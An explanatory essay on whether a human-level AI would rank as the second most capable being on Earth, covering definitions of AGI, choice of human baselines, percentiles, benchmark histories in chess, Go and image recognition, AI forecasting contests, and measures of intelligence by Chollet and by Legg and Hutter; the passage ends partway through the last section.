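# Would a human-level AI be the second most capable being on Earth? How to use human ability as a yardstick

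## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that does what people can do about as well as they do it. Researchers have compared machines with people since the early days of the field, and companies, journalists and forecasters now do so routinely. The comparison leads many people to assume that humans are the most capable beings on Earth and that an AI with human-level general intelligence would rank second, above chimpanzees, dolphins and every other being.

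A popular version of the idea comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. He wrote that humans have been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history and much longer, and will lose that place within a couple of years, if they have not lost it already. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also expects AI to become more intelligent than people, and regards AIs as new "beings", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Both men expect AI to be in second place only temporarily, after it has caught up with people and before it surpasses them.

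### Three readings of the claim

"Second most capable being" can compare one AI with individuals, AI as a kind with species, or one AI with organised groups. The answer can depend on the comparison.

Most current statements compare AI with individuals. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), ranked AI above himself at particular jobs. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often wrote a better small block of code than he would have. On one course assignment, it was the only model he tried that passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as three rivals' code. A Gemini model beat him at writing GPU kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went much further and said that AI models are now smarter than top scientists, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter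 Than the Brightest Human Scientists*.

Hotz compared AI with one man and Altman compared it with an elite, and an AI's rank depends on which people it is compared with. More than eight billion people are alive, so about four billion would outrank a system as capable as the median person, while hardly anyone would outrank one that matched the very best.

Other writers rank kinds of beings. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) worried that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, behind AI. A ranking like his has one entry for *Homo sapiens*, however many people there are, and one for AI. It needs a rule for scoring a whole kind, which could be based on its typical member, its best member, or everything its members achieve together.

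The last of those rules favours the reading that includes groups. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) counted nations, corporations and even parent-teacher organisations as "human" agents, because people are their central part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). He described a growing AI system that first roughly matches a "human baseline" and only later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

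Those two marks may be far apart, for a reason Roman Yampolskiy (2020) gave in *Human ≠ AGI*. One person can learn only a small subset of domains, and people cannot easily transfer their skills to one another to combine all human abilities in one person. An AI could combine them, at least in theory. Until it does, it might match any one person and still be less capable than a university or a large company.

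### What every reading assumes

Anyone who makes the claim, on any of these readings, assumes that beings can be ranked in a single order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this assumption, which they call the linear model of intelligence. In this model, every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The research group AI Impacts, in *The range of human intelligence*, likewise saw no good overall metric for comparing different organisms. Smith himself granted that no single unarguable measure of intelligence exists, but he still ranked humans and AI.

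The claimant also assumes that humans come first, though at many things they plainly do not. Bostrom's examples were bats, which interpret sonar signals better than people do, and calculators, which are better at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people cannot detect electrical fields in water. So "first" has to mean first overall or first at whatever matters most, and either meaning again requires a single order.

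Finally, "human-level" has to mark a place in that order. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, on the website Keep the Future Human, gives two reasons to doubt that it does. People differ so much in any given kind of cognitive work that no single level is the human one, and an AI could be far beyond people in some abilities while well below them in others. Also, an AI exactly equal to humans would tie with them for first place, so to come second it would have to fall a little short of humans and still beat everything else.

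The strictest definition of human-level AI makes it harder to picture such a machine ranking second. AI Impacts (2014) defined it as a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill. The machine's skills will not all reach human level at the same time, so by the time the last one does, the machine will be much better than a human at many of the others. Anyone who ranks a human-level AI second must therefore be using a looser definition, in which strengths make up for weaknesses. AI Impacts also considered that meaning, under the phrase "competitive with a human", and found it hard to define usefully. If the test is whether a company would pay more for the machine than for a worker, for example, a microscope might count as superhuman.

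### Capability and power

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes capability from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

Power is control over people and events, and it depends on resources, numbers, position and what others permit. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which has capability without power because it is better at sums than any human but dominates nobody. The same researchers think it plausible that humans dominate other species because they communicate and store information through culture and artifacts, rather than because each human is so clever. If so, the power of a species is poor evidence for the capability of its individual members.

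Writers easily slip between capability and power. Ngo's sentence about the second most powerful species concerns power. Smith began with intelligence but ended by comparing life alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger, which is dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The claim about the second most *capable* being concerns only capability, so an AI could satisfy it while running on an isolated computer that nobody consults.

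### Ultraintelligence, AGI and human-level AI

The oldest of the main terms, *ultraintelligent machine*, describes the top of the supposed scale. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good used the term for any machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He was comparing the machine with individuals, even the cleverest. He also observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones. Later writers mostly say *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains, which is close to Bostrom's definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

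The term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, came later, from two sources. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant AI that is roughly as complex and fast as the human brain, or more so, and that can take in general knowledge, work with it and reason from it. People also had to be able to use it in place of a human mind at essentially every stage of industrial or military work. He did not require these systems to be conscious or to resemble the brain. He cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

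Gubrud also doubted that AI would stop at human level. A machine that reasons as people do would not tire, would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and could be copied without first being educated for twenty years. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. The first known user of the term therefore gives little support to the idea of an AI slightly less capable than humans.

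Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought that title too controversial, and asked friends for something better. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* page, work on compiling the book started in 2001, which fits the earlier date. Goertzel liked the echo of the *g* factor, psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He had one reservation about the word "general", since no real system will ever be good at every kind of problem.

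AGI in this older sense means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, however well or badly it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Many people now define AGI as human-level, and some mean much more than that. Legg himself uses a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as composing symphonies or devising new scientific theories. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as performing at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human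 can do this. The same AI could therefore be AGI by one definition and fall far short of another, even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

The term *human-level AI* is also ambiguous. AI Impacts defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and then asks how much such a system can cost and still count. A system that did a person's work for ten billion dollars a year would show that machines can do the work, but would put nobody out of a job. It is also unclear whether machines would have reached human level at hairdressing if they replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these ambiguities by using a stricter term, *high-level machine intelligence*. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so only just matching people would not be enough.

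### Benchmarks, percentiles and jagged profiles

Measuring a system against people requires three more terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A judge can use both to compute the system's *percentile*, the share of that group it outperforms.

A percentile is easy to confuse with a percentage of right answers. Suppose a system answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If 95 of 100 people drawn from the general public scored lower, the system is at the 95th percentile of the public. If only 20 of 100 specialists scored lower, the same score puts it at the 20th percentile of specialists.

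Burnell and colleagues propose to work out such a standing separately for each of ten cognitive faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system might score above the median person in all ten, or above 99% of the sample in all ten. It might also excel in several and fall below the median in others. A *jagged profile* is a set of abilities far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. For example, the press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, yet systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. The claim gives the AI a single place in a ranking, but a system with a jagged profile has no obvious single place.

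### Why people took humans as the mark

Humans were the only known example of what AI researchers wanted to build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call them the textbook example of general intelligence. They cite Goertzel's explanation that researchers focus on human-level AGI because it is a concrete target that makes evaluation easier. Burnell and colleagues add the practical motive that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would have countless uses.

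A stronger defence of the term "human-level" is based on what humans have done. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out that humans built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees do not write anything, not even bad scientific papers. On this view, our ancestors crossed some threshold after their line split from that of the chimpanzees, and "human-level" is a good enough name for intelligence past that threshold, even if intelligent aliens might be better than us at chess and worse at abstract mathematics.

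Goertzel, in Musser's article, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" because nothing suggests that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard isn't apes, which presumably have general intelligence too. The comparison with chimpanzees partly answers these objections, since humans developed writing and rockets and chimpanzees did not, which is hardly an arbitrary difference. But that difference is between species, and it took a great many people thousands of years to produce, so it cannot show where one person, or an AI that matches one person, would rank.

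### The steps, in order

Nobody can check a ranking while these choices remain open. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *Human* is often the loosest word of all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) traces the apparent success of many performance-based claims to the quiet choice of a favourable comparison group, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) likewise concludes that "human-level" results depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. The order of work matters too, since a percentile means nothing before someone has named the group, and no one can combine scores from tests that were unfair to one side. A judge should therefore:

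1. choose the people who set the human level;
2. choose the abilities that count, and the cost at which the AI may exercise them;
3. test the people and the AI on equal terms;
4. decide whether the scores combine into one ranking, and with what weights;
5. place the other candidates: animals, AI as a kind, organisations, humanity as a whole, and many copies of one AI;
6. hold forecasts and announcements of human-level AI to the same written choices.

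## Choosing which people set the human level

Writers use at least five standards for "human-level" AI: the median adult, a well-educated adult, a skilled professional, the best person alive, and the best person at each separate task.

### Five possible standards

The median adult is the one whom half of all adults outperform. Many readers will take "human-level" to mean this person's level, and because the group includes all adults, nobody can pick a flattering sample. But the median adult cannot do most skilled work at all. Most adults would score zero on a test of Hungarian or programming, so a machine that also scored zero would match the median.

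Roman Yampolskiy makes fun of this standard in *Human ≠ AGI* by imagining a company that unveils an AI which can neither multiply 317 by 913 nor memorise a phone number. Its makers explain that the AI is human-level because most people can't do those things either. Modelling the machine on one real person would not help much, because very few people can do research in quantum physics, and those who can lack many of the skills of nurses and translators.

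Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans don't qualify, because machines can already do things that no unaided person could learn, such as estimating what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording. On his definition, AGI is the same as superintelligence, and human-level AI falls short of it. Most writers set a far lower bar for AGI, but his distinction would still hold with a lower bar, because no single person has all human abilities.

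*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems in ten cognitive domains, uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. Burnell and colleagues similarly propose a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually acquire at school. This standard suits tests of broad knowledge and reasoning, but its level depends on how much schooling counts as a good education.

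One reason to compare AI with skilled professionals is that an employer considering an AI for a job cares how it compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. Surveys about high-level machine intelligence similarly refer to human workers. But the comparison group changes with the task, from accountants to nurses to translators. Nobody belongs to all these groups, so an AI that met the professional standard in every field would have a wider range of skills than any person.

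The best person alive is the right comparison if only a few people can do the task, or if the question is who comes first. Outside games and sports, however, people seldom know who is best. The best human performance also changes over time. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) lists Magnus Carlsen's 2014 chess rating of 2882 as the highest any human had reached. That rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess computers, because top players learn from them.

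The strictest standard compares the AI with the best person at each task. Keep the Future Human uses this standard for "full" AGI, and suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of merged into one. An AI that met it would outrank every individual, so it could not rank second to any of them. The same essay also defines "weak" AGI at average human level and "partial" AGI at expert level, so the people AGI is compared with can vary even within one essay.

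### The Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), is the best-known attempt to combine several standards in one scheme. It rates a system's performance on six levels and separately records whether the system is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples given |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software |
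| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the 1970s |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
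| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to count as a general AI at that level. Morris and colleagues leave the exact share open, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, a rating that is long out of date.

The word "skilled" limits the percentiles to adults who have the skill in question, so a judge would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Reaching "Competent" therefore requires much more than the median adult can do, at least for skills that few people have.

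Different definitions of AGI also fall on different levels. Morris and colleagues think that Legg's definition, among others, fits the Competent level. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Exceptional, two levels higher.

### From percentiles to places

A percentile becomes a place in a ranking once the size of the group is known. If an AI outperforms *p* per cent of a group of *N* people, the number of people above it is *N* × (1 − *p*/100), and its place is one more than that. The world has roughly six billion adults, which gives these figures:

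| Percentile among all adults | Adults above the AI |
|---|---|
| 50th | 3 billion |
| 90th | 600 million |
| 99th | 60 million |
| 99.9th | 6 million |
| 99.9999th | 6,000 |
| about 99.99999998th | 1 |

An AI at the 99th percentile of six billion people would rank below about sixty million of them, roughly the population of Italy. To rank second among individuals, it would have to outperform all but one person.

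An ordinary human baseline can't show that an AI is the second most capable being on Earth. Suppose that 1,000 adults chosen at random take a test and none of them beats the AI. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that the share of all adults who would beat it could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the sample size (with 95% confidence). Here that is 0.3%, or 18 million adults worldwide. Evidence for second place has to come from contests that attract the best people, as chess tournaments do.

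An AI's percentile can change enormously depending on whether it is compared with all adults or only skilled ones. Suppose one million people have a certain skill and everyone else is worse at it. An AI at the 50th percentile of that million is outranked by 500,000 people, which puts it above 99.99% of all adults. It is only average among skilled people, but far fewer people outrank it than outrank an AI at the 99th percentile of the general public.

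Each of these rankings covers only one task. Half a million people could outperform an AI at each task without any one person outperforming it at every task, because the people who translate better than it does are mostly not the people who are better at surgery. Whether the AI ranks above or below those people overall depends on how a judge combines the scores.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

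The choice of group would hardly affect the date at which AI became human-level if machines went from matching the median person to matching the best within a few months, but it would matter a great deal if they took decades. AI Impacts measured how long this took for several tasks. Katja Grace studied three board games, and Rick Korzekwa studied image recognition.

| Task | Human beginner level | Best human level | Years |
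|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

For chess, Grace used Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another. A program from 1957 seems to have played at a beginner's level, about 800 points, though AI Impacts warns that the early figures are not very reliable. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the human record. By these dates, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the human record. They would still have taken 40 years by the date many people would give, 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, though one match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

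The evidence for Go is similar. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, though this date depends on informed guesses. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook became champion without ever beating him, so 1994 may be slightly too early an end date.

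Image recognition is the exception, but its human baseline came from only a few people. The task was to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the beginners were five volunteers with a median error rate of 19%. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%, although the best volunteer had only 11%. The top human level was 5.1%, set by the better of two people who had practised, and a program beat it in 2015. Nobody trains for years to label photographs, as people do for chess. If thousands did, the best of them would probably make fewer errors, and programs would have taken longer to get from the beginner level to the top one.

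Even if human ability spans a wide range, a machine may not stay in second place for long. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. The peak ratings of Kasparov and Carlsen are only 31 points apart, so a program improving at that pace would go from Kasparov's to Carlsen's in under nine months, even though it can spend decades within the range of human players.

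### The case for a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, drew the scale of intelligence with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side and the chimpanzee far below them. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes and rejects the argument behind such pictures. According to that argument, all human brains have nearly the same design, so human abilities must fill only a narrow band of what is possible. AI would then cross that band very quickly, without spending years as an employable but mediocre worker.

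There is some evidence that the range of human ability is narrow. A reader's comment on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler for the claim that, when an ability has a scale with a true zero, as running speed does, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. The post itself argues the opposite, that on many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

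Both can be right, because they are about different things. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range. A runner who is twice as fast as another may be only slightly ahead on the scale of all possible speeds, but engineers might still need a long time to get a machine from the slower runner's speed to the faster one's.

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) suggested a reason why the pace might change. She noted that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. The human range in chess is about 2,100 points wide, so crossing it through hardware alone would have taken 35 to 70 doublings. She also estimated very roughly, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. An AI that gained as much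 from each doubling of hardware would need only seven doublings to cross the range. Grace called this an open question, and thought that progress in narrow AI still suggested that general AI would cross the human range slowly.

A reader replied to her that the best chess players are both talented and very highly trained. Training could therefore account for most of the gap between a beginner and a champion, while people's general intelligence could differ much less. AI crossed the human range quickly in image recognition, where even the best people had practised only briefly. That fits this explanation, but one case with seven human subjects is weak evidence.

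In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument strong but Grace's data very convincing overall. One way to reconcile them, which he credits to Grace, is mutational load, the burden of slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries. Two brains built to the same plan could then perform very differently, as two cars of the same model do if one has a faulty engine. This seems to answer the argument from similar brains, but it leaves open how fast a new kind of AI would cross the range of human ability.

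### Forecasting contests between people and bots

Forecasting is a more recent case, in which the machines are mostly general language models with added research software. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional human forecasters give probabilities for the same events. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, combined each team's answers into one forecast and compared the two. A score of zero would have meant that the teams did equally well.

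At first the bots made no clear progress. The professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead then fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer. A lead of 0.26 is far too small to distinguish from luck, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal, since the true difference could be a few points either way.

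The answer also depends on which forecasters are compared. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring, so the best bot came fifth among them. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. People who say that "AI" has caught up with professional forecasters mean the best AI forecasters.

Other contests support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. A month later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He has worked with a company that makes forecasting bots, but he cited public standings, which showed bots in five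 of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup at the time, including first. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the top humans on traditional questions, and that ordinary models were about six months behind.

The bots went from a clear defeat to near parity in about a year. That is much faster than in chess and gives some support to those who expect AI to cross the human range quickly. But the Metaculus contests cover only the last part of that range, because they matched bots against professionals. They do not show when bots first matched a beginner, so nobody can compare this one year directly with the 49 years that chess took.

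### Changing the group in mid-argument

The most common error in claims about human-level AI is to compare an AI with one group of people and then draw a conclusion about another. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. Everyone ahead of it was among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it also came 33rd in that group, which put it only in the top 61%. Both figures are correct, but a writer who takes the first as proof that the bot rivals committed forecasters has switched from the larger group to the smaller one.

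The claim that a human-level AI would be the second most capable being on Earth often depends on changing which people set the human level partway through the argument. The argument is that humans are the most capable beings and the AI is human-level, so it comes just behind them. The first premise is plausible for the best people, or for humanity as a whole, but the second usually refers to a typical adult or a typical professional. If both premises use the same standard, an AI equal to the median adult has three billion people above it, and an AI equal to the best person alive ties for first.

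Sceptics make the opposite error by setting the human level at a standard that hardly any humans meet. For example, someone may grant that an AI writes better code than most programmers, but deny that it is human-level because it has not matched Einstein.

A reader can spot a change in the comparison group by replacing every "human", "people" and "expert" in an argument with the group that somebody measured, then checking whether the same wording fits throughout. A shift from "average" to "best" is a warning sign. The replacement can also show that a claim is narrower than it sounds. For example, "AI reached human level at recognising images in 2012" becomes "AlexNet did better than the median of five volunteers".

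## Choosing which abilities count

After choosing which people to compare an AI with, a judge still has to choose which abilities to compare. A chess engine outplays everyone alive, but it ranks near the bottom on a test of everything people do in a week, because it can't write a letter or find its way out of a room.

Most definitions of general intelligence are based on the mental faculties people have, the work people do for money, how efficiently a system learns new skills, or its total success across every environment that a computer could simulate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by whether an AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how far the tasks extend beyond what humans can do. The difference between what someone can do and what they can learn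 can be large. For example, a gifted twelve-year-old can do few adult jobs but could learn most of them.

### Human faculties

Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties that a generally intelligent system should have:

| Faculty | The ability to |
|---|---|
| Perception | take in and process sensory information |
| Generation | produce speech, text, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | focus on particular stimuli, thoughts or parts of a task |
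| Learning | gain knowledge and skills from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | store information and retrieve it later |
| Reasoning | draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles |
| Metacognition | know, monitor and control one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | plan, suppress impulses and switch between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | find effective solutions in a particular domain |
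| Social cognition | interpret social information and respond appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight. Burnell and colleagues took the list from research on human cognition, and they use it to describe what a system can accomplish, however it does so. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The list is therefore useful for diagnosis. For example, a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects. But they say researchers have yet to show how closely each faculty predicts performance in real work.

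Psychologists' intelligence tests cover fewer abilities. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists five areas in the Stanford-Binet test: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. The Wechsler test for adults includes vocabulary, arithmetic, picture completion and assembling objects. Neither has a section on recognising speech or picking up a cup. Nearly everyone who takes the tests can do those things, so including them would not help to compare people. A machine may lack abilities that people share, so a list for machines has to include them. IQ is also a relative score, with an average of 100 for people. Legg and Hutter think it would suit machines badly because some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

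DeepMind's list comes from human psychology, so it leaves out many abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perceiving lidar, which measures distance with laser light, something AI systems can already do. They also leave touch and smell for a later version, so a tracker dog's sense of smell wouldn't count. Conversely, they accept that some aspects of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant to machines. Attention matters when a system has limited cognitive resources, so a system that could process a whole scene at once would have less use for it.

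Burnell and colleagues choose to ignore how a system produces its answers, but their definition of reasoning would not normally include automatic pattern matching. A judge who sees only correct answers can't tell whether reasoning or pattern matching produced them. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw a complete profile of any system.

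### Paid work

OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar test in 2005, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote. He thought systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks "for which humans get paid".

Applying such a definition requires no theory of the mind, and employers already know a lot about how well people do their jobs. An AI that met it would also change most people's lives, while an AI that scored excellently in metacognition might not. The word "autonomous" usefully excludes tools that work only while a skilled person operates them.

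But the answer depends on which jobs people do. An AI without a body might qualify in a country of office workers but not in a country of farmers, where it couldn't outperform people at most of the work.

An AI could even stop meeting the definition because firms adopt it, without any change to the AI itself. Suppose a country pays $60 billion a year for clerical work and $40 billion for care work, and an AI outperforms people only at clerical work. That is 60% of the work by value, so the AI meets the definition. Firms then adopt it, and the price of the same clerical work falls to $5 billion, while care still costs $40 billion. The AI now outperforms people at only 11% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition.

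A judge can avoid this by fixing the list of occupations, the year and the weights in advance, as anyone writing the definition into a contract would. The weights matter because "most" can mean most hours, most wages or most occupations. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would have to test the AI on an ever-growing set of tasks. A dated list stops that growth but becomes less relevant as jobs change.

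People also do many difficult things without pay, such as raising their own children and settling quarrels between friends. A list of jobs doesn't help rank chimpanzees or dolphins either, because people rarely employ them.

### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using an ability they could have applied to many other things. A developer can give a machine the same skill without that ability, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying practically unlimited training data.

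One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three other quantities. *Priors* are what the system already knows about the task at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution remains to be worked out even with the best possible use of the training examples and of what the system knew at the start. He measures all three against the length of the shortest program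 that solves the task. Roughly, each task then contributes this amount:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The judge weights the tasks by their value and takes the average.

Two hypothetical learners, Ada and Ben, end up equally good at a new kind of puzzle, so each has a skill of 1. Both knew a fifth of the solution at the start, so each has priors of 0.2. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Ada needs ten examples, and the relevant information in them gives her an experience of 0.3. Ben needs a hundred because he misses most of what each example could teach him. The same information is new to him each time he misses it, so his experience adds up to 1.8.

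- Ada: 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0
- Ben: 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25

Ada and Ben would score the same on a test of final skill, but on Chollet's measure Ada is four times as intelligent at this task. A program with 90% of the solution built in would score far lower than Ben, even with perfect skill. It would have little left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty might be 0.05, and with experience of 0.05 it would score about 0.05.

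Chollet would compare only systems that can learn the same tasks, start with similar prior knowledge and reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. For this purpose he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that Chollet considers innate in people.

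For some purposes, skill matters more than learning speed. A patient wants the surgeon who operates best, however long she took to learn. The exact measure is also impossible to compute, because no general method can find the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet concedes that measuring priors in full would be impractical too. Judges therefore have to use substitutes such as ARC, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

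His formula also leaves out money, time and energy, though he says a judge could add them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt ARC puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. This doesn't show which system learned more from less information, but it does show that "human-level at ARC" means little without a price per puzzle. Legg and Hutter would leave the amount of computing a system uses out of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but an employer choosing between two systems will still want to know what each one costs.

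### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter looked for a definition that would suit any being or machine. They reviewed dozens of earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
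- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
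- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all computable environments.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

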